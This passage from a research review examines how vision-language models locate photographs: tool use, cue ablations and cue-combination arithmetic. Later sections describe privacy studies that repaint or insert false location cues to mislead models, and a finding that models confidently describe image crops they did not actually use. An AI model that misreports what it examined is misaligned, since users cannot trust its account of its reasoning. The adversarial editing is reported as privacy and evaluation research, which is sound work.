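The researchers first tried reinforcement learning alone, but the model gave very short answers and seldom used the tools. They therefore began by training it on about 2,000 worked examples, in which another model had proposed areas to enlarge and queries to search for. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 pictures, with a reward of 1 for the right country, 2 for the right province and 4 for the right city.

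Wang and colleagues tested GeoVista on GeoBench, a new set of photos, panoramas and satellite images unrelated to the GeoBench that Epoch AI describes. GeoVista named the right city for 72.7 per cent of the images, compared with 32.6 per cent for the original Qwen model and 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original Qwen had access to the same tools, so access alone cannot explain the 40-point gap. Wang and colleagues credit GeoVista's reasoning habits and its use of tools, especially web search. They retrained it without the worked examples, without reinforcement learning and without the graded reward, but they never removed the zoom tool, so how much zooming contributes is unknown.

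The same test included three other models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to manipulate images while answering general visual questions. DeepEyes named the right city for 30.6 per cent of the images, Thyme for 30.2 and Mini-o3 for 11.3, all below the original Qwen. Mini-o3's median error was about 13,000 km, worse than random guessing, so many of its replies probably contained no usable location. The other two results suggest that training a model to zoom does not by itself make it better at geolocation.

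### Zooming without other tools

*Thinking with Map* tests zooming directly. Its agent has a zoom tool and five map tools, which search for businesses and landmarks, look up their details, and display street maps and satellite images. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without additional training, one type of tool at a time and tested it on 2,500 recent street-level pictures from China.

| Tools | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
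|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12% | 28.01% | 39.82% | 60.07% |
| Zoom | 1.48% | 26.53% | 35.36% | 53.60% |
| Web search | 1.77% | 29.34% | 36.73% | 49.73% |
| Maps | 16.16% | 28.11% | 33.80% | 44.61% |

With the zoom tool, the model placed nine more pictures within 500 metres of their true locations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it placed about 160 fewer within 750 km, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

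The researchers blame the losses at long distances on noisy results from the map tools, such as wrong search hits. That can't explain the loss from zooming, because a crop contains nothing from outside the picture. The model may sometimes have used up its turns on crops and given no answer. If these missing answers were random, accuracy would have fallen by the same proportion at every distance. It fell by 11 per cent at 750 km and 200 km but by only 5 per cent at 25 km, so any missing answers must have been mainly on harder pictures. Alternatively, close-ups may have drawn the model towards misleading details and away from the general look of the scene, as one would expect if it relied on appearance recognition.

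Models that haven't been trained to zoom may be bad at it. In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to use three tools: zoom, text search, and a web search for images matching a chosen crop. Only zoom is limited to the photograph. The model was first trained on about 4 million photos to give coordinates directly, then learned to use the tools through 4,427 worked examples and reinforcement learning. The table gives its accuracy on Im2GPS3k at different stages of training and with different tools switched on.

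| Version of the model | 1 km | 25 km | 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tools | 8.5% | 32.3% | 62.6% |
| After the 4 million photos, no tools | 18.1% | 42.5% | 74.8% |
| Fully trained, zoom only | 12.0% | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| Fully trained, text search only | 14.0% | 42.0% | 64.0% |
| Fully trained, text search and zoom | 12.0% | 38.0% | 68.0% |
| Fully trained, both searches | 22.0% | 47.0% | 72.0% |
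| Fully trained, both searches and zoom | 22.5% | 48.3% | 73.5% |

In the paper's comparison of tools, the fully trained model with only the zoom tool beats a "no tool" version by almost 6 points at 25 km. But that version's figures are identical to the untrained model's, so the gain reflects all of the training as well as zooming. The model trained on the 4 million photos and using no tools is a better baseline, and it beats the zoom-only version at all three distances in the table.

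The paper also attributes a final improvement from 47.0 to 48.3 per cent to zooming. The results for the partial sets of tools are all whole numbers, which would be very unlikely with the full 2,997 photos, so they probably come from a sample of about 100. Chance alone can shift a result by five points in a sample that small, so it could explain both the improvement and the 4-point fall when the model had zoom as well as text search.

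The trained model hardly ever zoomed. The model made 1.53 zoom requests per picture before training, 0.20 after the worked examples, and 0.07 after reinforcement learning, or about one for every 14 pictures. The training discouraged zooming from the start, so this decline doesn't show that the model learned from experience that zooming was useless. The reward included a bonus for each text search and for well-placed image searches, but zooming earned no bonus and invalid rectangles were penalised. The instructions also told the model not to zoom before an image search.

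### What search and maps add

Search and map tools give a model facts it may not have stored. In the test on Chinese pictures, maps raised accuracy within 500 metres from 1.12 to 16.16 per cent. A model that can read a shop's name can look up its branches and their coordinates, then compare the surroundings with the picture. The results for maps match those of the complete untrained agent, which also has the zoom tool, so zooming may have contributed to the gain. But zooming alone added only 0.36 percentage points. The model could apparently read many of the names already but lacked the locations of the places.

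Such locations can be found in an atlas, so knowing them is different from knowing visual cues. Maps also made guesses about the region worse, lowering accuracy within 750 km by over 15 percentage points. Reinforcement learning, partly on pictures from the same Chinese collection, more than made up for this loss, raising accuracy within 750 km to about 73 per cent. Accuracy within 500 metres rose only to about 19 per cent. The researchers did not train a version without tools, so the improvement could come from better use of the maps or from learning more about China.

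REVERSE shows a milder version of the same pattern. The fully trained model was 5.8 points more accurate at 25 km than the model trained only on the 4 million photos, but 1.3 points less accurate at 750 km. Image search may also find a copy of the test photo, because Im2GPS3k consists of Flickr photos and the search did not exclude Flickr pages, which can reveal coordinates. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk but saw no sign that it affected the results.

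One example shows how a crop can mislead a search. An image search with the whole picture correctly identified a sculpture in Zuccotti Park, New York. The untrained Qwen model had seen the sculpture, but it rejected the result because the buildings looked more like Chicago. It then searched with a crop, which returned a misleading match in Chicago, and gave that as its answer. The trained model accepted the first result and got the right city.

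Web search had mixed effects on accuracy in EarthWhere. On the country questions, accuracy fell by an average of 1.72 per cent when models could search. GPT-4o's fell by 13.2 per cent, though Qian and colleagues do not specify whether this is a relative change or a change in percentage points. They suggest that these pictures contain too little detail to search for. In one of their examples, GPT-4o identified the trees and fencing in the background and answered correctly without search, but missed both and answered incorrectly with it.

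The street-level puzzles contain more text and other searchable details. Search raised the average score for place names by 6.5 per cent on both sites, from 72.2 to 76.9 on YouTube and from 21.4 to 22.8 on Bilibili. GPT-4o again did slightly worse with search on both.

On the YouTube puzzles that ask for coordinates, search raised the six models' average accuracy within 1 km from 47.3 to 57.0 per cent. Within 200 km, the average fell from 81.4 to 79.0 per cent, a change small enough to be due to chance. As with maps, search helped mainly with finding the exact location. Some of this gain may not reflect geolocation skill, because the puzzles come from public videos that reveal the answer, and the models could have found the videos or discussions of them.

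### Whether models use the crops

A model can request a crop, describe it and answer correctly even if the crop did not influence the answer. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained to zoom. Each model answered questions about small details in large pictures, with and without the zoom tool. The table shows results on two of the three benchmarks, V\* and HR-Bench 8K.

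| Model | V\*, with zoom | V\*, without | HR-Bench 8K, with zoom | HR-Bench 8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 81.8% | 83.8% | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| PixelReasoner | 82.5% | 79.9% | 65.4% | 66.5% |
| CodeV | 80.6% | 77.7% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

Zooming never added more than about 3 points on such questions, although it should be especially useful for them. Across all the benchmarks, the model did better without zooming in three of the nine comparisons.

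The researchers also repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model at several points during the process. Its accuracy on V\* without the cropping tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent, although it was trained with the tool throughout. The finished model scored 85.5 per cent with the tool. Training therefore improved its unaided accuracy by over 11 points, and the crops added about 2 more.

In another test, the researchers replaced the first crop that a model requested with a random part of the picture that did not contain the object in question. DeepEyes still described the object as visible in 98.8 per cent of cases, and PixelReasoner did so in 56.9 per cent. When the replacement was a plain black image, both did so at least 95 per cent of the time. CodeV, however, reported that the object was missing in 87.9 per cent of cases when given a correct crop. These results show that a confident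 description of a crop is poor evidence that the model has looked at it, but the test covers only the first reply after the crop and does not measure the effect on final answers. The same caution applies to o3's 25 crops of Willison's photograph, although nobody has run this test on o3.

According to Zhao and colleagues, three earlier papers from 2026 found that most of the gain from this kind of training comes from the model getting better at working without tools, and that the images the tools return contribute less. The papers are *With Tools or Because of Tools?* by Guo and colleagues, *Thinking with Tools, Not with Pixels* by Shao and colleagues, and *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* by Ma and colleagues, which deals specifically with cropping and zooming. Zhao and colleagues do not mention geolocation when they cite these papers, and none of their own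 benchmarks tests it, so it is uncertain whether the finding applies to locating photographs.

Their explanation for why models ignore the crop would also apply to geolocation training. Many training questions can be answered from the whole picture, so rewarding correct answers reinforces whatever the model did, including ignoring the crop. Similarly, a model can often guess the country without zooming in, and GeoVista's reward depended on the place it named. Running GeoVista with its zoom tool switched off would test this directly.

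Zooming can help when the training requires it. Zhao and colleagues wrote questions about objects no larger than 64 × 64 pixels and trained a model only on those that met the condition

accuracy with the picture and the correct close-up − accuracy with the picture alone ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum gain. They rechecked this during training, because a question that needs a close-up at first may stop needing one as the model improves. Even though the questions were about tiny objects, only 22.6 per cent of those they checked qualified. The resulting model scored 77.3 per cent on HR-Bench 8K with the zoom tool and 71.5 without it. It also judged correctly whether the object was in the crop 94.5 per cent of the time. Nobody has trained a geolocation model this way, so the weak results for GeoVista's relatives and for untrained models may underestimate what zooming could do.

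### Knowing where to look

A crop helps only if it contains the right part of the image. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B answered 88 per cent of the questions in V\* correctly, and that in about 74 per cent of its errors the main cause was enlarging the wrong area. The model was also less certain when writing crop coordinates than when writing ordinary reasoning, with an average entropy of 0.522 per token for coordinates and 0.229 for reasoning. Rewarding crops that contained enough evidence to answer the question raised accuracy on the three benchmarks by 4 to 5 points.

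Choosing an area to zoom into should be harder in geolocation than on V\*, where the question names the object to look for. "Where was this taken?" does not indicate whether the useful detail is a bollard, a roof or a distant pole. The evidence from REVERSE is less clear. Part of its reward encouraged the model to choose the same areas for image search as a stronger model, but removing that part left accuracy within 25 km unchanged at 45.4 per cent. Either the rest of the training had already taught the model where to crop, or the exact area matters less for an image search than for reading a small detail.

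EarthWhere also tested models with written descriptions of visible features such as poles, so they did not have to find the right area of the image themselves. The descriptions generally raised scores. GPT-4o scored lower, which Qian and colleagues attribute to its limited ability. GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved, which suggests that they had either missed these features or failed to use them, so perception was probably part of what limited them.

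The test can't show how large that part was. EarthWhere has 861 clues for 310 street-level puzzles, fewer than three each on average, so a prompt with three clues often contained every clue for the puzzle. The clues also come from people who had already located the place. Mentioning a pole indicates to the model that the pole matters, even if the model had already detected it but not used it. The model may also connect facts it learned from text more easily to a written description than to the pole's appearance.

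The written clues helped most of the models, while zooming alone helped little or not at all in the geolocation tests. This tentatively suggests that picking out the relevant details is a bigger obstacle than image resolution, though the models and pictures were different. Researchers could check this by giving a model an enlarged crop of each clue without any description. If the crops helped as much as the written clues, the model only needed the right details pointed out and enlarged. If they helped much less, the model was failing to recognise what the crops showed or to connect it with what it knew.

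## What happens when cues are removed from the picture

A cue ablation removes or hides a cue in a picture and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The result doesn't depend on the model's own account of which cues it used. A good ablation changes nothing else in the picture, a standard that the published experiments only partly meet.

### How a cue ablation works

A cue ablation has four steps:

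1. A detection program finds every instance of one class of cue, such as text or vehicles, and marks its pixels. The marked area is the mask.
2. The researchers cover the mask with a flat colour, blur it, or use inpainting, which fills the hole with plausible new content.
3. They give the altered picture to the model with the same prompt as before.
4. They compare the answers for the original and altered pictures.

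Lee and colleagues, who ran ablations on CLIP, measure the effect as

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original pictures − accuracy on the altered pictures

They also report the switch rate, the share of pictures for which the answer changes. The accuracy drop can't exceed the switch rate, because every correct answer a model loses is also a changed answer. The drop can be much smaller if the model mostly switches from one wrong answer to another, or gains about as many correct answers as it loses.

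Any hole damages a picture, wherever it is. It can cover other cues, and it makes the picture look unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers therefore need a control, a second copy of each picture with a random mask that covers the same number of pixels. The effect of the cue itself is then

net effect = accuracy with the random mask − accuracy with the cue removed

Suppose a model is right on 60 per cent of the originals, 55 per cent of the pictures with random masks and 45 per cent of those without text. Removing the text lowers accuracy by 15 points, but random masks alone lower it by 5, so only 10 points are due to the text. The masks must have equal areas because some cues are far bigger than others. Sky can fill a third of a picture and a number plate hardly any of it, so removing the sky could lower accuracy more even if the plate were the better cue.

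Whatever replaces a removed cue can itself be evidence. A grey box hides the cue but shows that something was there and roughly what shape it had. A long, thin box on a car's bumper still suggests a European number plate rather than an American one. Inpainting hides the gap but adds new content. If a program replaces a row of palms with bare pavement, the image shows a street without palms, which counts against places where palms are common. In the formula for combining cues, the term for palms should disappear, but a term for "no palms" replaces it. A program that generates new objects can do worse by adding a house or tree typical of somewhere else. A wrong guess could then mean either that the model needed the removed cue or that it relied on the new one.

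A small drop in accuracy after a cue is removed does not prove that the model ignores that cue, because the rest of the picture may support the same answer. In an example from *GeoCloak* (2026), a model still answered Columbus, Ohio, after the main cue was removed.

### Hiding the text

Li and colleagues, who built IMAGEO-Bench, tested how much o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro depend on text. They detected signs, shop names and number plates in the images and compared the models' accuracy with and without them.

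| Pictures and model | Right city, with text | Right city, without | Median error, with text | Median error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| Street scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| US places, o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| US places, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

Both models' city accuracy fell by roughly half on the street scenes, but by only 6 to 7 points on the American places of interest. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text. Street signs often contain a place name or at least reveal the language, whereas many of the American pictures show interiors or chain stores, whose names appear all over the country.

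They call this a controlled ablation, but they do not state how many pictures they used, how they covered the text, or whether they tried random masks. Their description even leaves open whether they altered any pictures. They may have compared pictures that contain text with other pictures that don't. In that case, the accuracy on the whole set would be a weighted average of the two groups:

overall accuracy = s × accuracy with text + (1 − s) × accuracy without text

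where s is the share of pictures with text. o3's overall city accuracy on the street scenes was 42.0 per cent, which gives s = 80 per cent. Gemini's was 44.1 per cent, which gives 83 per cent. Both are believable shares for street scenes, so the figures are consistent with a simple split, although masking could also have produced them.

Pictures without text are more likely to show country roads, and Li and colleagues found that models do worse on rural scenes. If the drops of 23 and 28 points come from comparing pictures with and without text, they include the effect of everything else that a country road lacks. Masking the text without a control would instead add the damage from the masks. Either way, the drops probably overstate what the text contributes.

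Some of the effect must be real, judging by the models' outputs. Gemini located a motorway in Shoreline, just north of Seattle, from signs that gave an exit number and the distances to three later exits. Little else in a picture of an American motorway could have identified the spot. In a picture of Riga, it recognised two words as Latvian, which identified the country, and then cited the cobbles and a pink building with a stepped gable. o3 placed a street in the Philippines to within about 12 km without any place name. It reasoned that warning signs in English, together with coconut palms and tangled overhead wires, suggested a country where English is an official language.

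Hiding all the text removes several kinds of evidence. Using the Shoreline signs requires reading them and knowing where places are. Recognising Latvian or the design of a number plate, which is hidden along with its letters, is closer to a GeoGuessr player's knowledge of cues. The English signs were useful only when combined with the scenery. The large drop on street scenes therefore mainly suggests that models rely heavily on text, which does not favour any of the three explanations.

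When text was removed, half of o3's guesses were still within 187 km of the true location and half of Gemini's within 111 km, so the models could often find the right region without reading any. Text seems to have helped mainly with finding the right city. Cue knowledge, visual reasoning and appearance recognition could each explain the accuracy that remained, which is only part of the models' full accuracy.

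### Four kinds of cue in Los Angeles

Lee and colleagues did use random masks of equal area. They collected 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles, including Hollywood, Pasadena, Venice Beach and Long Beach. The task was to identify which of the eight parts each image came from, so random guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

Unadapted CLIP, which compares each image with eight captions that name the areas, was right 39.0 per cent of the time. Training a simple classifier on the unchanged encoder's output did not help. Adapting the encoder with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable parts and leaves the original weights alone, raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, and retraining the whole encoder raised it to 82.1 per cent.

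The researchers then used detection programs to find text, vehicles, vegetation and sky in the 1,363 test images. They filled the holes left by removing them with a simple inpainting method that extends the surrounding pixels inwards. This method does not generate new houses or trees, so it adds less false evidence than an image generator would. They left roads and buildings alone because filling such large areas could have changed the geometry of the scene. The table shows how many answers changed after each removal.

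| Removed cue | Unadapted CLIP | LoRA | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetation | 97 | 108 | 104 |
| Sky | 60 | 77 | 64 |
| Text | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| Vehicles | 9 | 26 | 15 |

Removing text changed the fully retrained model's answer for only two images, so accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.15 points. Removing vegetation changed 7.6 per cent of its answers. No single class mattered much, since removing any one of them changed fewer than 8 per cent of answers.

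Vegetation and sky affected the answers most, but they also tend to cover more of a picture. The figures in the table for the cue masks do not subtract the effect of the random masks. Lee and colleagues warn against using them to rank the cues by importance, because the masks differ in size and the detection programs differ in quality. The 1,363 images also include any in which the program found nothing to remove, so a rare cue would have a low count even if it were decisive wherever it appeared.

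Another reason the count may be too low for vegetation is that a smooth patch where trees used to be still shows how much of the picture they filled. The model may therefore lose the type of tree but keep the amount of greenery, which varies between the eight parts of the city more than the area of any other cue.

### Blurred and shuffled streets

Lee and colleagues also altered whole images. They reduced one version to the outlines of objects and heavily blurred another. Blurring removes small details such as lettering but preserves colour and the rough arrangement of the scene. They divided accuracy on the altered images by accuracy on the originals to get the share of accuracy retained.

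| Model | Original | Outlines only | Share retained | Blurred | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 39.0% | 21.5% | 0.55 | 22.1% | 0.57 |
| LoRA | 78.4% | 32.1% | 0.41 | 42.0% | 0.54 |
| Fully retrained | 82.1% | 38.3% | 0.47 | 45.2% | 0.55 |

They conclude that the adapted models make more correct guesses from the altered images but do not retain a larger share of their accuracy. The second finding depends partly on how they calculated that share. Random guessing scores 12.5 per cent, which inflates the share most for the weakest model. After subtracting 12.5 points from every score, the share retained under blurring is 0.36 for unadapted CLIP and 0.47 for the fully retrained model. For outlines, the shares are 0.34 and 0.37. The retrained model therefore seems to get more of its skill from colour and coarse layout than the original figures indicate, though it still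 loses over half of its skill when blurring removes the fine detail.

The researchers disturbed the layout by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. Shuffling 16 × 16 pixel squares changed unadapted CLIP's answers for 12.4 per cent of images and the fully retrained model's answers for 42.9 per cent. With 64 × 64 pixel squares, which leave more objects whole, the figures were 5.3 and 17.2 per cent.

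Shuffling large squares changed more than twice as many of the retrained model's answers as removing all the vegetation, as expected under the appearance view. But the comparison is not quite fair, because shuffling alters the whole image. Shuffling 16-pixel squares also reduced unadapted CLIP's accuracy on a standard collection of object photos from 89.7 to 33.9 per cent, so at least some of the effect comes from cutting objects into pieces.

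That fall means shuffling changed at least 56 per cent of unadapted CLIP's answers about objects, compared with 12.4 per cent of its answers about Los Angeles. Part of the difference may come from having eight possible answers for the streets and about a hundred for the objects. But the difference also suggests that unadapted CLIP identifies neighbourhoods largely by colours and textures, which survive shuffling, and that training on local images made the arrangement of the scene matter more.

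The arrangement the adapted models learned may be specific to particular streets. More than half of the test images were taken at the same coordinates as a training image but faced another way, and 80 per cent were taken within 50 metres of one. Lee and colleagues state that their results apply to new views near familiar spots, not to unfamiliar areas.

They also varied the captions that unadapted CLIP compares with each image. Captions that described an area's architecture, vegetation and streets without naming it gave 36.2 per cent accuracy, almost as high as captions that included the name. When the researchers assigned each description to the wrong area, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent, slightly below chance. CLIP could therefore match general descriptions to pictures, but the people who wrote the captions had supplied the knowledge of what each area looks like.

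### Why a large model may behave differently

The text results for CLIP and o3 come from very different tasks, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Signs in Pasadena and Long Beach are in the same language, and the number plates and road lines follow the same rules. Cues like these distinguish countries but are constant across a metropolitan area, so removing them there can't show how useful they are for telling Austria from Slovenia.

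CLIP also received images of only 224 × 224 pixels, in which most signs are probably illegible. Even if it could read a street name, it has no language model to connect the name to other facts about the city. It could only choose the best match among eight areas. o3 can read a sign, recall where the street is, and propose any place in the world.

Training on 6,359 local images may also have taught the adapted encoders to recognise small differences in greenery and layout that general-purpose training doesn't require a model to learn. Vegetation and sky might also matter to a large model, because plants and light vary around the world, but the Los Angeles experiment can't show how much.

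### Repainting houses and plants

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, edited pictures and showed them to five large commercial models to find a way to protect people's privacy, not to explain how the models work. A program marked the houses, trees and plants in each picture, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, repainted them. The researchers prompted the generator to change the location to a different region or country, so the edits deliberately added false evidence as well as removing the real cues.

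The table shows the results on Street View images. The percentages suggest a sample of about 100.

| Model | Right country, original | Right country, repainted | Median error, original | Median error, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 37% | 107 km | 2,691 km |
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 35% | 127 km | 4,417 km |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 40% | 178 km | 2,979 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 205 km | 4,133 km |
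| Qwen3-VL Plus | 65% | 20% | 423 km | 5,502 km |

All five models lost between 45 and 55 points. Wang and colleagues report no control in which the generator repainted an equal area of something else, so it is unclear from these figures alone how much of the drop came from removing the old houses and plants and how much from adding new ones.

A second version of their method, which steers the new content towards a chosen location, comes closer to separating the two. The researchers ran it twice on a set of everyday photographs, once with a location in a different region of the same country and once with a location abroad. Both runs removed the same kinds of object, but the replacements differed.

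| Average of five models | Right country | Right state |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 100% | 100% |
| Repainted towards another region of the same country | 94% | 48% |
| Repainted towards another country | 73% | 66% |

Every model's country accuracy was 10 to 36 points lower when the replacements pointed to another country than when they pointed to another region of the same country. State accuracy showed the opposite pattern on average and for four of the five models. The models' mistakes therefore depended on what the generator had painted in. If the loss of the original houses and plants had caused most of the errors, the two runs should have given similar results. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 photos and exclude photos for which a model gave no usable location.

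The errors also grew unevenly. With a foreign target, GPT-5's median error rose from 5 to 104 km and its mean error from 20 to 2,977 km. Many of its guesses stayed fairly close to the true location, but a few moved to the other side of the world.

These results show that large models use houses and plants as evidence, but not how. A model that knows regional cues would be misled by a foreign type of roof or tree. So would a model that recognises overall appearance, because houses and greenery make up much of how a street looks. Visual reasoning should have helped the models notice when the new buildings conflicted with road lines or signs that the generator had left unchanged. They usually still named the right country on the everyday photos but usually got it wrong on the Street View images, which may have contained less evidence that the edits were false.

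### Cues that the experiments left in place

None of these studies removed bollards, road lines or utility poles separately. Lee and colleagues left the roads untouched, Li and colleagues grouped number plates with text, and Wang and colleagues repainted whole houses and trees. The cues that GeoGuessr players memorise most deliberately therefore have the least direct evidence.

Bollards also suit this method. They usually stand in front of grass or road, so a program can fill the hole without inventing much. Researchers could instead recolour a yellow centre line white, or swap Austrian and Slovenian bollards. The cue-knowledge and appearance views predict different results for the swap, which deliberately adds false evidence, but only about one known cue.

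Such a test would not need a huge collection, because each picture serves as its own comparison. If b is the share of pictures that go from right to wrong after the edit, c is the share that go from wrong to right, and n is the number of pictures, the standard error of the accuracy drop is

√[ (b + c − (b − c)²) / n ]

The standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance. With 400 rural scenes, b = 8 per cent and c = 3 per cent, the drop is 5 points and the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the effect would be clear. Comparing two separate sets of 400 pictures at around 60 per cent accuracy would give a standard error of about 3.5 points. Researchers would also need to submit the unaltered pictures twice, because a large model can change its answer even when the picture stays the same.

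The text test could be split in a similar way. Covering only the place names, while leaving words like the Latvian for "restaurant", would show how much of the loss comes from hiding names rather than hiding the language. Replacing the characters on number plates while keeping their colour and shape would separate the effect of the plate's design from that of its regional code.

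## Whether models rely on one decisive cue or many weak ones

If a model gives the same answer after a cue is removed, we can tell whether it had used that cue only if we know how strong the cues are and how the model combines them. We can compare the model's way of combining cues with the standard formula, which multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio per cue.

### A worked example

Suppose that before anyone looks at a photo, the odds that it comes from a certain country are 1 to 50. A weak cue is 5 times as probable in that country as elsewhere, and a decisive cue is 1,000 times as probable. Four weak cues together are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as probable there, which changes the odds to 625 to 50, or 12.5 to 1. That is a probability of 12.5 / 13.5, or 93 per cent.

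| Cues in the picture | Odds for the country | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| One weak | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Two weak | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Three weak | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| Four weak | 12.5 to 1 | 93% |
| One decisive | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| One decisive and four weak | 12,500 to 1 | 99.99% |

If the picture has only the four weak cues, removing one lowers the probability from 93 to 71 per cent. If it has only the decisive cue, removing it lowers the probability from 95 to 2 per cent. But if it has all five, the probability is still 93 per cent after the decisive cue is removed. An experiment that removes one cue at a time can therefore make the best cue in a picture look unimportant.

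False cues can do more damage. Suppose someone edits a photo to add a sign that is 1,000 times less probable in the true country than elsewhere. If all five true cues remain, the odds in favour of the true country fall from 12,500 to 1 to 12.5 to 1, which is still a probability of 93 per cent. If the sign replaces the decisive cue, the odds fall to 1 to 80, or about 1 per cent.

### Cues with a common cause

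Like the formula, the example assumes independent cues, but cacti, yellow grass, bare soil and a dusty road often appear together because they all result from a dry climate. The correct ratio for two cues is

P(1 and 2 | A) / P(1 and 2 | B) = P(1 | A) / P(1 | B) × P(2 | 1, A) / P(2 | 1, B)

where P(2 | 1, A) is the probability of seeing cue 2 in a picture from A that already contains cue 1. If every picture with cacti also has the other three features, those three add nothing, and the combined ratio is 5 rather than 625. The correct probability is then 9 per cent, but a reasoner that multiplies all four ratios arrives at 93. If each further cue still adds a ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 40 and the correct probability is 44 per cent.

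This overconfidence can also change the answer. Suppose countries A and B are equally likely at first. Three fully overlapping cues each favour A by 5 to 1, and one independent cue favours B by 20 to 1. Treating all four cues as independent gives odds of 125 to 20 in favour of A, but counting the overlapping cues only once gives 20 to 5 in favour of B.

### Hiding a cue and painting in a false one

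*GeoCloak* describes a program that edits photos so that models can no longer locate them. The researchers tested it on 172 social-media-style photos, many with shop fronts or signs. For each photo, o3 lists the visible cues and estimates how relevant each one is to the location. The program then ranks them by

score = 0.8 × (1 − v) + 0.2 × r

where v is the area of the cue and r its relevance, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula favours small objects. A building front that covers 30 per cent of the picture and has the maximum relevance scores 0.76, while an object that covers 1 per cent and has no relevance at all scores 0.79. The top-ranked cue is therefore not necessarily the most informative one.

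Another program outlines the top cue, and an image generator makes three versions of the photo: one with the cue removed, one with it replaced by something misleading or less revealing, and one with a false cue added. o3 then guesses the location of the original and the three versions, and the program keeps the version that moved o3's guess furthest. The researchers also tried covering the same cue with a white patch or blurring it. The table gives o3's accuracy.

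| Version of the photo | Right country | Right state | Right city | Right street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 72.4% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| Top cue covered in white | 95.5% | 67.0% | 25.4% | 9.8% |
| Top cue blurred | 93.2% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 10.1% |
| Top cue removed | 95.6% | 68.5% | 22.1% | 11.9% |
| Top cue replaced | 75.9% | 46.6% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| False cue added | 71.4% | 42.7% | 13.2% | 4.9% |
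| Version that moved o3's guess furthest | 72.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% | 3.1% |

Covering the top cue lowered city accuracy by only 3 points, which could be chance. Adding noise to the whole picture raised o3's city accuracy to 32.6 per cent, and since noise should not help, differences of this size mean little. The false cue had a far larger effect, lowering city accuracy by 15 points and country accuracy by 26.

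The paper's photo from Columbus, Ohio, illustrates both results. o3 first cited the Tiffany and Gucci shops in the picture. After the editor removed the Tiffany shop front, o3 kept its answer and cited the rest of the scene instead. When the editor added a plaque reading "Plaza Marie Jose Marti", o3 answered Coral Gables, Florida. The paper calls keeping the answer after the removal compensatory reweighting. In the worked example, the answer also stays the same, but without any change of weights, because the other cues were already sufficient.

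The generator paints the false cue inside the outline of the top cue, so "adding" a cue may also hide the original. But removing the original from the same area lowered country accuracy by only 2 points, so most of the drop in accuracy came from what the generator painted there. The same program edited the same part of each photo in both tests, a control that the experiment with repainted houses and plants lacked.

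Where the researchers made the edit also mattered. When they ran the whole procedure on the lowest-ranked cue instead of the top one, o3's country accuracy stayed at 96.5 per cent. With a randomly chosen cue, it was 87.3 per cent. A false cue may work best where it replaces a strong true one, as in the worked example, or a false sign may look more natural on a signpost than on a hedge.

### Models that did not help to design the edits

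o3 chose the cues, wrote the editing instructions, selected the final version and then took the test. The edits might therefore have exploited weaknesses peculiar to o3. To check this, the researchers gave the selected photos to seven other models that had played no part in making them.

| Model | Right country, original | Right country, edited | Right city, original | Right city, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
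| o3 | 97.7% | 72.2% | 28.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 83.4% | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 65.7% | 44.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.1% | 39.1% | 21.1% | 5.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.9% | 49.7% | 16.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 46.7% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.9% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 47.7% | 10.1% | 12.6% | 1.2% |

Six of the seven models lost more country accuracy than o3 did, so the edits also worked on models other than the one that designed them. Some of the losses may come from general sensitivity to altered pictures, since plain noise reduced Claude Opus 4's country accuracy from 89.1 to 56.6 per cent. The researchers also gave these models only the final versions, so the test can't show whether hiding a cue affects them as little as it affected o3.

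They repeated the test on FairLocator, a set of 600 street views from 60 cities around the world. Country accuracy fell from 74.1 to 34.4 per cent for o3, from 86.7 to 44.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 34.5 to 12.8 for GPT-4o. The drop for o3 was 40 points, compared with 26 on the social-media photos. Ordinary street views may contain weaker evidence of location, which would make a false cue more influential. But the country was also easier to get right for the social-media photos, which came from a collection that covers only California, as Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Where You Think*. A model misled into naming another American city would still get the country right.

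### Several false cues that agree

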